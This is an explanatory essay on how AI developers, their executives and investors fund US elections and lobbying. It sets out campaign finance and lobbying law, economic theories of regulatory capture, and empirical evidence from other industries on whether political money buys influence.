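# AI developers as political donors and the risk that they shape their own regulators

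## How AI developers can lawfully spend money on politics

AI developers are companies that train and sell advanced general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Legislators in the United States and elsewhere are still working out what these companies must do before they release a model and what they must report when one causes harm. The companies, their executives and their investors spend heavily on US elections and on lobbying. An AI developer can therefore sell a product that lawmakers are about to regulate while helping to fund the elections that choose those lawmakers.

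The Campaign Legal Center, a non-profit that wants tighter limits on political money, says in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that the industry gave over $180 million to election groups ahead of the 2026 midterms. The Center compares the AI industry's methods to those of the oil, pharmaceutical and, most closely, cryptocurrency industries.

### Companies, executives and investors

That total includes money from three kinds of donor. A company can give its own money, as Anthropic did when it funded Public First Action, a non-profit that favours stronger AI safeguards. An executive can give personal money. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife are among the main funders of Leading the Future, a network of election groups that favours light rules and one national framework. Investors can also give, and the network's other main funders are the founders of Andreessen Horowitz,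 a venture capital firm with a stake in OpenAI.

The law treats political spending from a company's treasury differently from spending from a person's bank account. The source of the money also affects who is responsible for it. A gift from Brockman's own fortune is not a decision by OpenAI, although a candidate targeted by the advertising may not care much about the difference. Accounts of the donations often blur this distinction. The Campaign Legal Center lists OpenAI itself among the donors, while Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* names Brockman, alongside investors such as Ron Conway and one company, the AI startup Perplexity.

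Corporate political spending on this scale is fairly new. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, recalled in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* that Silicon Valley's political money used to come mainly from executives' personal gifts and from corporate committees with low limits.

### Gifts to candidates and employee-funded committees

Federal law has barred corporations from giving directly to candidates for federal office since 1907, as Souter (2003) noted in the Supreme Court's opinion in *FEC v. Beaumont*. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers campaign finance law, explains in its guide *Communications and other support by corporations and labor organizations* that spending in consultation with a candidate, or at the candidate's request, also counts as a contribution to that candidate. An AI developer therefore cannot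 pay a senator's advertising bill or run its own advertisements at the senator's request.

Executives and investors can give to candidates as individuals. The FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) lists a limit of $3,500 per candidate per election. Primary and general elections count separately, so one person can give a candidate $7,000 over a campaign. They can also give a national party committee $44,300 a year. In public filings, campaigns must name donors who give more than $200.

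A company can also set up a separate segregated fund, usually called a corporate PAC (political action committee). The company pays the running costs, and individuals may each contribute up to $5,000 a year. An established fund may give up to $5,000 per candidate per election. The company may ask for contributions only from its stockholders, its executive and administrative staff, and their families. According to the FEC's *Who can and can't contribute to the SSF*, it may not add its own money to the fund or reimburse employees through bonuses. The statute, published on govinfo, also requires anyone who asks an employee for money to explain the fund's political purpose and the right to refuse without reprisal. The fund reports to the FEC who its donors are and what it gives.

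These sums are small beside what an AI developer can afford. The large money travels by other routes.

### Super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with their campaigns. Money spent for or against a candidate without such coordination is called an independent expenditure. Two court decisions in 2010 made super PACs possible.

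The first was *Citizens United v. FEC*. Citizens United, a non-profit corporation, wanted to pay cable companies to offer its film about Hillary Clinton free on demand shortly before the 2008 primaries. The law at the time banned corporations from funding such broadcasts, and the Supreme Court struck down the ban. The Court rejected the reasoning of an earlier ruling, which had accepted that large corporate fortunes could distort elections because a company's wealth does not reflect how much support its ideas have. Preventing corruption could still justify limits, but the Court held that independent spending does not cause corruption or the appearance of it. According to the FEC's summary of the case, the ruling left the ban on corporate contributions to candidates intact and upheld the disclosure rules.

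Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, the federal appeals court in Washington struck down limits on individuals' gifts to groups that only spend independently. The judges reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can a gift to a group that does nothing else, so the government has no good reason to cap it. The FEC's current rules also let these groups, known as super PACs, take unlimited sums from corporations.

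The district court that ruled earlier in *SpeechNow* had not been persuaded by this. According to the FEC's account of the case, it warned that nominally independent groups were well placed to sell access to politicians and that donors would hide behind misleading names. The appeals court addressed the second concern by keeping the registration and reporting requirements, so a super PAC must tell the FEC who funds it. A voter who sees only the advertisement learns less. Leading the Future spends through committees called Think Big and American Mission, and the committees affiliated with Public First Action include Jobs and Democracy and Defending Our Values, but none of these four names mentions AI.

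In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that corporate spending distorts political debate, which is close to the usual complaint that a few rich AI companies will drown out everybody else. A legislature that wants to cap independent spending has to show that it causes corruption, and the Court has already held that it does not.

### Non-profits and inaugural committees

Both AI networks also include a 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit named after a section of the tax code. These "social welfare" groups may lobby without limit and may campaign, provided that campaigning is not their primary activity. No fixed percentage defines "primary". *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung 2025), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that the Internal Revenue Service weighs the facts of each case, including money, staff time and use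 of resources. The agency proposed clearer rules in 2013 and received a record number of public comments, but never finalized the rules. Congress has since used spending bills to stop it from writing new ones.

Companies and individuals may give unlimited amounts to a 501(c)(4) non-profit, which generally need not name its donors publicly. Chung (2023) told Congress that current regulations do not require these groups to report donors' names even to the tax authority. When one of them gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing may show only the non-profit. The public knows about Anthropic's gift to Public First Action because Anthropic announced it. Axios reported in February 2026 that Anthropic was the group's only disclosed donor, and that Build American AI, the non-profit linked to Leading the Future, did not have to disclose its donors.

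Inaugural committees, which a president-elect appoints to run the inauguration ceremony and related events, raise money after the election. Corporations may donate to them but foreign nationals may not, and the FEC confirms that the law sets no limit on amounts. A committee must report everyone who gives $200 or more, but the FEC's *Inaugural committees* puts the deadline at 90 days after the ceremony, when the new administration is already making policy.

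Europe has no close counterpart to the super PAC. The EU's 2014 regulation on European-level political parties capped what any person or company could give such a party at €18,000 a year. The rules for national parties vary widely by country. France has barred companies from funding parties and candidates since 1995, while Germany does not cap company donations to parties.

### Lobbying

Lobbying goes on between elections and has no spending limit. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires only registration and reporting above certain thresholds. The Act defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid to make more than one contact with a covered official on a client's behalf, and who spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over a three-month period. A lobbying firm must register a client that pays it more than $3,500 in a quarter for this work. A company with its own lobbyists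 must register once its lobbying costs exceed $16,000 in a quarter.

*Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), issued by the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House, illustrates the test with an employee who spends a quarter of her time on a legislative issue. She contacts her company's congressman in June and again in August. The second contact makes her a lobbyist, and the company must register. By the same test, a chief executive who meets a dozen senators over a year is not a lobbyist if lobbying takes up less than a fifth of the job. The list of covered officials includes members of Congress and their staff, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, and political appointees, but it leaves out most career civil servants, the people likely to draft a technical standard for AI models.

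Registered companies and firms file quarterly lobbying reports. The GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), an annual audit by Congress's watchdog, lists the main contents: the client, the lobbyists' names, general issue areas, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and the income or expense. The reports do not name the individual officials contacted. Lobbyists also report their political contributions twice a year. The US Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia handles enforcement.

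Companies tend to combine these routes. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.* (Conway, Hall and colleagues, 2026) followed 836 companies that were in the S&P 500 at some point between 2008 and 2025. Those that spent more on lobbying also tended to give more in campaign contributions. Contributions rose before elections, and lobbying rose when policymaking was busiest. The sample ends in June 2025, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed its shares, so it excludes both and describes large American companies in general.

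### Who oversees AI developers at the end of 2026

The United States has no agency that licenses advanced AI models. Congress could create one, but at the start of December 2026 it had passed no general law on these models. Some states have acted before Congress. New York's RAISE Act, for example, requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. Federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject, therefore matters a great deal to both networks.

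The nearest thing to a federal regulator is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the Commerce Department that assesses the safety of new AI models. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carried an Associated Press investigation. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), another version of the story, adds that the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Testing is voluntary. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reported that the White House finalised a framework for checking models' hacking abilities in August 2026. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the White House had still not released the text in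 September.

The European Commission's AI Office has stronger powers. It supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the rules. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the government's science department, tests advanced models and publishes research but cannot forbid a release.

In an older industry, a company that wants gentler treatment has to win over an agency with a statute, a permanent staff and years of precedent. US legislators have not yet decided whether AI will have such an agency, what it could forbid, who would appoint its head or whether state laws would remain in force. AI developers may therefore gain more by influencing a few legislators now than by arguing with the regulator's staff for years later. Michael Beckel of Issue One, a group that seeks to reduce money's influence in politics,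 told Michigan Public that election spending helps determine who is involved in shaping new legislation.

Most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can usually block one, which should suit a donor who wants no federal rules. But Leading the Future wants a national framework to replace the states' rules, so it needs 60 votes just as its opponents do, and one seat rarely decides whether a bill gets them. Molly White, an independent researcher and critic of the tech industry, argued in the same report that the spending is largely a message to other candidates who might take a position on AI regulation.

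### Regulatory capture and conflict of interest

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues count a policy outcome as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. People often use the term more loosely, for any success an industry has with government.

Suppose an AI developer's lobbying leads to a law that requires every developer to report serious accidents. If the reports help prevent harm at a reasonable cost, the company had influence and the public benefited. But if the company also wins an exemption that covers only its own models, and accidents go unreported as a result, the exemption is regulatory capture. The same loophole would be bad law but not capture if it came from careless drafting that no company asked for.

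The test applies equally to a company that wants strict rules. Many commentators use "capture" only when established firms seek heavy regulation to keep newcomers out, but Wei and colleagues also count lobbying that leaves rules too weak. The first part of the test is hard to apply because people disagree about what the public interest in AI requires and are tempted to call any policy they dislike captured.

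Companies can also capture a regulator without making donations. Information capture works by controlling what regulators know, through the supply, framing or sheer volume of technical material. Cultural capture works through shared background, social ties or the high status of industry experts.

A conflict of interest arises when a person or body with a duty to act for others also has a private interest that could sway how they carry out that duty. It can exist before anyone has made a policy. An official who owns shares in an AI developer and helps decide how the government tests its models has a conflict, even if every decision turns out to be sound. A company that lobbies openly for itself does not have one in this sense, because it owes the public no such duty, but it acquires one if the government asks its staff to judge whether its own models are safe. Legislators who owe their seats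 to an industry's advertising are harder to classify. They have a duty to the public and a strong reason to please the donor, but none of the money reaches them personally.

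## What economic theory predicts when a regulated company can pay

Campaign advertising can change how a legislator votes even though the legislator doesn't personally receive the money. Economists have modelled how this kind of spending can buy favourable rules since the 1970s. In most of their models, politicians want to stay in office, and a company will pay for a favourable rule if the rule is worth more to it than the price. The economists had railroads, sugar growers and drug cartels in mind, so applying their models to AI developers takes some care.

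### Concentrated gains and dispersed costs

The US government protects sugar producers with subsidies and import barriers. In 1998 these policies earned producers about $1 billion and cost consumers about $2 billion, according to GAO estimates that Chamon and Kaplan cite in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013). The cost was about $7 for each of roughly 275 million Americans. That is too little for most people to write to a senator about, but a sugar company with millions at stake will hire a lobbyist.

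The economist Mancur Olson explained in the 1960s why large groups whose members each have a small stake rarely organise. Members benefit if the group succeeds, whether or not they helped, so most leave the work to others. A handful of companies can organise more easily, because each has enough at stake to contribute its share and can see which of the others are not contributing. George Stigler of the University of Chicago drew on Olson's work to argue that compact groups of producers usually win contests with larger groups, according to ProMarket (2021), a publication of the university's Stigler Center.

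Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. In his account, political parties supply it in exchange for votes and resources. Voters are in a weak position because they choose one representative to decide hundreds of questions, and a single vote has too little influence to justify learning about each one. Outsiders also have little reason to learn about a policy that hurts each of them only slightly. A representative who refuses ten large industries therefore gets little credit from voters, and all ten will work to elect someone more obliging.

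AI developers look well placed by this reasoning, since they are few and rich and a single statute can matter a great deal to each of them. But people would notice a serious AI accident far more readily than they notice the cost of sugar protection, and Stigler expected politicians to act on anything a majority feels strongly about. He also expected organised opponents to make a difference. For example, states with more livestock relative to their rural population were slower to license veterinarians, whose customers include a well-defined group, livestock farmers.

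Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although later writers treat it as the founding text on the subject. The article's main claim is also too strong. A critic in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among its five core weaknesses, and Stigler's own statistics gave the claim limited support. When he tested whether larger and more urban occupations won licensing laws earlier, more than half of the relationships he measured were not statistically significant.

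Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, revised the theory in 1976 by giving voters more weight. In his version, a politician needs both industry support and votes, and stops doing favours when the next one would lose more support than it gains. Suppose an industry wants a legislator to drop ten safety tests, and she starts with those the public cares about least. Dropping the first brings in campaign money worth 1,000 votes and loses her 200. By the fifth, she gains 600 votes and loses 600, so she stops there, and the industry gets about half of what it wanted. On this account, rules are normally only partly useful to the public, so finding some public benefit in a law does not rule out industry influence over the rest of it.

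### What a politician charges for a rule

Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, made the exchange precise. They were studying tariffs, but the method works for other policies. Each interest group tells the government how much it will contribute for each policy the government might choose. The government then picks the policy that gives it the highest total of

contributions + *a* × public welfare,

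where *a* measures how much the politician cares about the public compared with money. A saint would have a very large *a*. A politician with *a* = 0 would sell to the highest bidder.

Suppose a legislator must choose between a strict rule for AI models, which gives the public welfare of 100, and a lax rule, which gives 90. She gives public welfare a weight *a* of 0.5. Without any payment, the strict rule is worth 50 to her and the lax rule 45, so she chooses the strict one. A developer that would gain 30 from the lax rule only has to pay her the difference of 5, which leaves it a profit of 25.

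Now a rival company enters, willing to pay up to 20 for the strict rule. The strict rule is now worth 70 to the legislator, so the developer must pay 25 to make the lax rule worth as much. That is still less than 30, so the lax rule wins. The rival pays nothing, because it offered money only for the strict rule, but the legislator gains from its offer, which raises the developer's payment from 5 to 25.

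If the legislator cares more about the public, with *a* = 2, the strict rule is worth 200 to the legislator before anyone pays and the lax rule 180. The developer must cover that gap of 20 plus the rival's offer of 20. It will not pay 40 for something worth 30, so the strict rule holds. Without the rival's offer, the developer could have got the lax rule for 20, even from this fairly public-spirited legislator.

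The welfare figures cover everyone, including the companies. When the lax rule passes, the developer gains 30, the rival loses 20 and everybody else loses 20, for a total loss of 10. Nobody bids on behalf of everybody else. In this model, a company that lobbies for strict rules can protect the public only when its own interest matches the public's. If the lax rule were better for the public by the same margin of 10, a company that wanted the strict rule could still buy it for 5 if nobody opposed it.

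The model assumes that politicians and donors can make a deal and keep it. In practice, explicitly trading a vote for money is bribery, and a super PAC cannot legally coordinate with the candidate it helps. But it can publicly announce which positions it will reward. Grossman and Helpman (1994), in *Electoral Competition and Special Interest Politics*, also modelled two parties whose positions are fixed on ideological questions but flexible on everything else. The parties choose their flexible positions to attract both voters and contributions. Money should therefore have the most effect on questions where candidates have not yet committed themselves, and a new subject such as AI is likely to include many of these.

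### Influence by threat

A company can also punish politicians who refuse to cooperate. In the model in Dal Bó and Di Tella's *Capture by Threat* (2003), politicians who want to be re-elected always choose good policies if left alone, but even honest and able ones sometimes choose bad policies when pressure groups can harass them.

*Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006), a later paper, models a pressure group that can combine a bribe with a threat. The title is Spanish for "silver or lead", the choice that drug cartels gave Colombian judges. An official accepts if the bribe is at least as large as the cost of doing the favour minus the harm threatened for refusing. Suppose the favour costs the official 10, counting conscience and the risk of getting caught. A group that can only bribe must pay 10. A group that also threatens harm worth 8 need pay only 2, because the official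 ends up 8 worse off whether they accept or refuse.

As a result, groups with less to gain now find it worthwhile to exert influence, so favours become more common even as bribes shrink. Public office also becomes less attractive, so able people stay away from it. Dal Bó and colleagues count lawsuits, smear campaigns in the press and negative advertising as harm, as well as physical harm. A ban on gifts would not protect officials from these threats. Di Tella told ProMarket that he had known people in government who took no money and still could not deliver good regulation, because they feared what would happen to them and their families.

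Chamon and Kaplan added threats to the theory of campaign finance. In their model, a group's offer to one candidate can depend on what the opponent does. For example, two candidates might have equal chances of winning, and a group with $10 million might want a lax AI rule. Backing the rule lowers a candidate's chance of winning by 3 percentage points, because informed voters dislike it. The group's $10 million in advertising would raise the chances of whichever candidate it helped by 6 points. The group announces that if only one candidate backs the rule, it will spend all the money helping that candidate.

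Backing the lax rule raises a candidate's chance of winning whatever her opponent does. Her chance rises from 47% to 50% if her opponent also backs it, and from 50% to 53% if her opponent refuses. Both candidates therefore back it, their chances remain equal, and the lax rule is adopted whoever is elected. The group still has its $10 million, so campaign finance records would show no spending by the group.

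In Chamon and Kaplan's model, when a race is uneven, the group gives money to the likely winner and threatens to fund her opponent if she refuses to cooperate. In their example, the group gives the stronger candidate $2,000 and threatens to give her opponent $10,000. This wins as much support as a $12,000 gift would without the threat, but the public record shows only the $2,000, a sixth of the pressure on her.

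Contribution limits weaken threats because a group cannot threaten to give more than the law allows. Chamon and Kaplan calculated that eleven sugar industry committees, each able to give $10,000 to an opponent, could have threatened every winner of a House seat in 1998 with $110,000 in donations to the other side. Over 435 seats that comes to $48 million, about 40 times what the industry's committees gave to House candidates. A group can use the same money to threaten many candidates at once, as long as few of them defy it. Independent expenditures have no limit, so a super PAC can make threats much more effectively than these committees could.

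The theory is hard to test because a group that spends nothing may have made a successful threat or may have no influence at all. For money spent openly, it predicts that a group that only wants a policy will never fund both sides of a race and will give mostly to safe winners, while a group that wants a particular person elected will spend in close races. Contributions in House elections from 1984 to 1990 followed these patterns, although a donor who only wants access to people in power would also favour safe winners.

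Threats must also be believable. Candidates will ignore a group that never punishes anyone, so a group may spend far more to defeat one opponent than that seat is worth. Molly White interprets the AI networks' spending as a message to other candidates, which fits this logic.

### Why companies spend so little

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why, if political favours are so valuable, there is so little money in politics. Sugar is the standard example. The industry's political action committees contributed $2.8 million in the two-year election cycle that ended in 1998, when protection was worth about $1 billion a year to the industry. Over the two years, it gave roughly $1 for every $700 it gained. A company that could buy more favours at this rate should spend much more.

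Contributions may buy very little. In *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder set out the view that a single contribution is only loosely connected to a candidate's prospects or a legislator's decisions, and suggest that people donate largely because they value taking part. Tests of the Grossman and Helpman model offer some support for this. Goldberg and Maggi, in *Protection for Sale: An Empirical Investigation*, found that US trade barriers in 1983 broadly fitted the model. But on their estimate, as Chamon and Kaplan report it, policymakers would give up $98 in contributions to avoid a $1 loss of public welfare. With *a* at 98, the lax AI rule in the earlier example would cost the developer 980 even without a rival, so the developer would not pay for it.

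But in these models a company can also buy a lot of influence for little money. The unopposed developer paid 5 for a rule worth 30 because it only had to compensate the legislator for the small part of the public's loss that she cared about. Threats can reduce the visible payment to zero.

Donors may also give in ways that records miss. Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues (2024), in *Unobserved Contributions and Political Influence*, argue that a modest personal contribution can be a sign of a wider relationship, in which the donor also recruits other donors, makes introductions or funds groups that do not disclose their donors. They found that candidates did worse after a major donor died, and that the donor's own recorded gifts could not explain the effect. This is hard to explain with the threat theory alone, because candidates would lose little from a major donor's death if such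 donors were mainly a threat.

How to interpret the AI industry's $180 million depends on which of these explanations is right. If contributions buy little, the companies and their investors may be wasting much of it. If their influence comes mostly from threats or hidden support, the total understates it. Spending may also be rising because two organised sides are bidding against each other, as in Grossman and Helpman's model. In the worked example, the developer's payment rose from 5 to 25 while the law stayed the same.

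### Influence through information and shared beliefs

Companies can also change what officials think a rule will do. The developer in the first example had to pay 5 because the legislator believed the lax rule would cost the public 10. If the developer persuades her that the cost is only 2, it has to pay only 1. If she comes to believe the lax rule is better, she will support it without payment.

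A developer can persuade an official to favor a lax rule without capturing the official, because it may be right about the rule and may know things about its models that no official could discover alone. But an official who depends on companies for the facts cannot tell when the companies are wrong.

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, studied how companies can overwhelm a regulator with information. Her main example is pollution rules written by the US Environmental Protection Agency. When an agency proposes such a rule, the law requires it to consider everything that interested parties submit, with no limit on length. Companies with large technical and legal staffs can keep up a stream of letters, meetings, formal comments, petitions and appeals for years. The agency's staff fall behind, and groups with less money drop out because they cannot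 afford to read it all. At twenty pages an hour, two analysts at a small charity who split a 5,000-page submission would each need more than three working weeks to read their half.

By this stage a company can prevail over its opponents without winning the argument, because, as Wagner writes, it "need only wear them down". This can happen even to officials who are determined to resist. It can also happen without anyone intending it, because a company that fears a court challenge has good reason to put every possible point on the record. So evidence that an agency's staff are honest, or that a company acted in good faith, does not rule out information capture.

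Wagner's argument concerns agencies that write binding rules through public consultation. It will apply more directly to AI if Congress creates such an agency. While testing remains voluntary, the more pressing problem may be that the government gets too little information, since developers can choose what to show it.

Cultural capture, in which regulators come to think like the industry, is harder to identify. The law professor James Kwak developed the idea to explain why US financial regulators were so accommodating before the 2008 crisis. As ProMarket summarises his argument, regulators are more likely to adopt the positions of people they see as part of their own group or as having high status. Bankers offered material rewards, but they also persuaded regulators that deregulation was good for the public. Engstrom (2013) contrasts cultural capture with the older theory, in which some interests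 win because they have more at stake and can organise more easily.

In AI, an official might have trained in the same laboratories as a developer's researchers, and might share their friends and admire their work. None of that is improper, and some of it is desirable in someone who has to understand the technology. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak concedes that the theory is difficult to prove. Regulatory decisions have many causes, and nobody collects data on the social lives of regulators and lobbyists. An official who agrees with a developer may have absorbed its outlook or may have reached the same conclusion from the evidence.

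### Rules that are too weak and rules that shut out competitors

Besides seeking weaker rules, an industry can seek rules that protect existing companies from new competitors. Stigler thought every industry with enough political power would try to control entry. He noted that the federal aviation regulator had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. The number of licensed interstate trucking companies in operation fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to 15,900 in 1959, while the freight they carried grew enormously.

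Stigler also explained why an industry would ask for rules when it could ask for cash. A subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it, so existing firms prefer rules, such as licensing, that keep new firms out.

A safety rule can have a similar effect without mentioning competitors. Suppose that testing and documentation cost $20 million a year for any company that trains an advanced model. That is 0.2% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $10 billion, but half for a start-up with revenue of $40 million. Peltzman has made this point about rules that may well be worth having. As Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) explains, large drug companies cope more easily than small innovators with the cost of proving that a medicine works, and many smaller banks left the market after the financial reforms of 2010.

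Politics does not always favour the largest companies. When the US government shared out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used each day, while the largest got only 3.8%. Stigler thought this was typical, because small companies have more influence in politics than in the market. Legislators can similarly favour small AI developers by exempting them or by applying the heaviest duties only to the most expensive models. Such a law would do little to keep start-ups out, although it may still hold back a mid-sized company about to cross the threshold.

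A developer that says it wants regulation could be pursuing either kind of capture. One that wants weak rules will ask for a law that requires what it already does, carries small penalties or replaces stricter laws elsewhere. One that wants protection from competitors will ask for licences and expensive tests, and will resist exemptions for small companies. The details of the request are therefore better evidence of the developer's aim than the fact that it asked for regulation. For example, federal preemption replaces many state laws with one national law. This lowers compliance costs, which helps small companies most, but it can also remove the strictest rules in the country. How far it does either depends on what the national law requires.

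A company may sincerely favour a rule that also benefits it, which is an obvious objection to treating such requests with suspicion. Its executives may believe that advanced AI is dangerous and also know that their company can afford the safeguards. Suppose a testing rule costs a developer 10 and wins it 25 in business from weaker rivals, for a net gain of 15. If the rule prevents accidents that would have cost the public 40, but costs the public 15 in higher prices, the public gains 25. The rule is then not regulatory capture, even if the company lobbied for it purely out of greed. If the rule prevents only 5 in accidents for the same rise in prices, the public loses 10, and the rule is capture if the company's lobbying produced it, even if its executives were sincere about safety.

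Motives still matter for predicting what a company will do next. One way to probe them is to ask whether the company would accept its stated aim without the commercial advantage. A developer that asks for strict testing could say whether it would support public funding to cover small companies' costs. A developer that opposes strict rules for the sake of start-ups could say whether it would accept them if start-ups were exempt. Neither answer would be conclusive, since someone who cares only about safety could have good reason to oppose the exemption if a small company might build a dangerous model.

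## What statistics and field experiments from other industries show

A company's political money could buy a great deal or almost nothing, depending on which of these theories is right. Researchers have spent decades trying to measure the effect, and their best evidence comes from older fields such as banking, nuclear power and patents. Many people think donations obviously influence politicians, while most political scientists think they obviously don't, according to *How Campaign Money Facilitates Access to Policymakers* (2015), a summary on the *American Journal of Political Science* website.

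### Why correlations mislead

Suppose senators who take money from AI developers vote for light regulation more often than other senators. The money may have changed their votes, or the developers may have given to senators who already agreed with them.

Comparing senators who received donations with those who did not can also understate the effect of the money, as Kalla and Broockman (2016) explain in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. For example, a developer might give nothing to ten senators who firmly support it, all of whom vote its way, and donate to ten who have doubts. If two of the doubters would have voted its way without the money and seven do so with it, the donations won five votes. But a researcher who compares the two groups will find that 70% of the senators who took money voted for the developer, against 100% of those who did not.

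Money can also affect legislators who never receive any. They may hope for a donation later or, as in the models of influence by threat, want to stop the donor from funding an opponent. Kalla and Broockman compare researchers who look only at money spent to police who decide that guns matter little in robberies because robbers seldom fire them.

Companies also do more to gain influence when they face a greater threat. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* reports that firms appointed between 10.3% and 28.9% more former regulators after the rules that applied to them became considerably stricter. A simple comparison would therefore show that companies that employ former regulators face stricter regulation, which a reader might mistake for evidence that the appointments had backfired.

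An experiment avoids these problems by assigning donations at random. Researchers can rarely do that, so most look for a comparison that comes close, such as one official's decisions about many different companies.

### Access to legislators

Kalla and Broockman ran an experiment in the summer of 2013 in which CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked 191 members of the House of Representatives for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. These representatives all belonged to the same party, and none had yet cosponsored the bill. In each district, the group had found about a dozen of its own members who had donated to political campaigns and were willing to attend.

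The researchers sorted the offices into groups of three with similar voting records, seniority and districts. One randomly chosen office in each group received an email describing the visitors as "active political donors". The others received the same email with the words "concerned constituents" instead.

Of the 64 offices told they would be meeting donors, eight (12.5%) offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with three of the other 127 (2.4%). Including all senior staff raises the figures to 18.8% and 5.5%. Differences this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the word "donors" had no effect. For meetings with the members themselves, the figures were 7.8% and 2.4%, but that difference is less certain. Donors were only slightly more likely to get any meeting at all (48% against 43%), so their main advantage was meeting someone more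 senior.

The offices that heard about donors were chosen at random, so shared politics can't explain the gap. But the experiment varied what the offices knew, not whether anyone had donated, and some staff may have taken the word "donors" to mean that the group cared more about the bill. The result also depends on a few meetings with senior people in one party about one bill. The experiment doesn't show whether policy was affected, because only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, at the same rate in both groups, and Congress never voted on it.

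The email did not say that the visitors had given money to the legislator they wanted to meet. Kalla and Broockman chose this wording partly because of *Citizens United*, to test whether offices would favour people for being donors in general, with no trade involved. The offices did favour them, but a better meeting is very different from the bribery the Supreme Court had in mind when it discussed corruption.

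A second experiment found no evidence that donors had such an advantage. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez tested how local governments in five states complied with requests for public records. The two results are compatible because a member of Congress can choose whom to meet, while a city must by law answer records requests from anyone.

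### Votes in Congress

"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?", by Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, surveys the research on what contributions achieve. According to Kalla and Broockman's summary of the survey, more than three-quarters of that research was inconclusive or came to opposite conclusions. This is the main evidence for the view that contributions buy little.

The survey is a good reason to doubt that donors simply buy votes, but a weaker reason to think that money has no effect, since many of the studies in this field share the problem of the ten doubtful senators. It also appeared in 2003, seven years before the court rulings that made super PACs possible. Most legislators would not abandon a known position for the few thousand dollars a corporate committee could give them, and a study of such contributions can't show what they would do for millions.

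Some later studies do find effects. Lambert (2015), in *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, a working paper on banks, reviews several of them. Mian, Sufi and Trebbi found that members of Congress who had received more money from the financial industry were more likely to support the 2008 bank bailout. In a later paper, they found that mortgage companies' contributions predicted votes on housing laws increasingly well as credit expanded. Legislators' long-standing sympathy for bankers does not easily explain this trend, because it should have affected votes as much at the start of the boom as at the end. However, the companies may have become better at identifying legislators who already agreed with them.

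Recorded votes may also be a poor place to look for influence. Party leaders, journalists and opponents can see them, and a legislator who switches sides has to explain why. Others have usually settled the wording of the bill before the vote. A company that gets an exemption into the text, or keeps a bill from reaching the floor, may leave no trace in the voting record. The chemical bill never came to a vote, so a study of recorded votes would have missed it.

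### Inspections and penalties

Researchers have found effects more readily in enforcement, where officials decide one company's case at a time and few voters are watching. *Flexing Muscle* (Gordon and Hafer, 2005) proposed that companies spend money on politics partly to warn regulators. An agency that punishes a well-connected company can expect a fight in Congress, which controls its budget and can call its officials to hearings. If the warning works, large donors would comply with the rules less than small donors do, yet the agency would monitor large donors less.

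Gordon and Hafer tested this on 63 privately operated nuclear power plants, using Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspection data and the political spending of the plants' parent companies, and found strong evidence for it. Large donors' plants did not comply better, as they should have if they were monitored lightly because they were better run. Gordon and Hafer's model also predicts that companies with publicly visible problems will cut their political spending, perhaps because an agency can hardly ignore a fault that everyone knows about. They found qualified support for this prediction, which is the opposite of what one would expect if trouble simply led companies to spend more.

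Still, 63 plants is a small sample, and the companies themselves chose how much to spend. Compliance is also hard to measure separately from inspection, because a plant that is inspected less often has more chances to hide violations.

Banks provide a much larger sample. In the published version of the working paper, Lambert (2019) found that banks that lobbied were 44.7% less likely to face severe enforcement actions by US regulators, such as orders to stop an unsafe practice. If regulators would otherwise have acted against ten of every hundred lobbying banks, a reduction of this size would spare four or five of them.

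Banks that lobby differ from those that don't, most obviously in size. In the working paper, Lambert therefore adjusted for the financial measures behind supervisors' ratings and compared lobbying banks with similar banks that did not lobby. He also repeated the analysis without the largest banks, and without those based in New York or Washington.

As a further check, he used two instruments, which are factors that affect whether a bank lobbies but have no other connection to how regulators treat it. One was the distance from the bank's headquarters to Washington, since lobbying costs more from far away. The other was the number of offices the bank had at the beginning. Distance is fairly convincing, although banks in different regions also face different local economies. The number of offices is less convincing, because regulators may treat a bank that started out large differently years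 later for reasons unrelated to lobbying.

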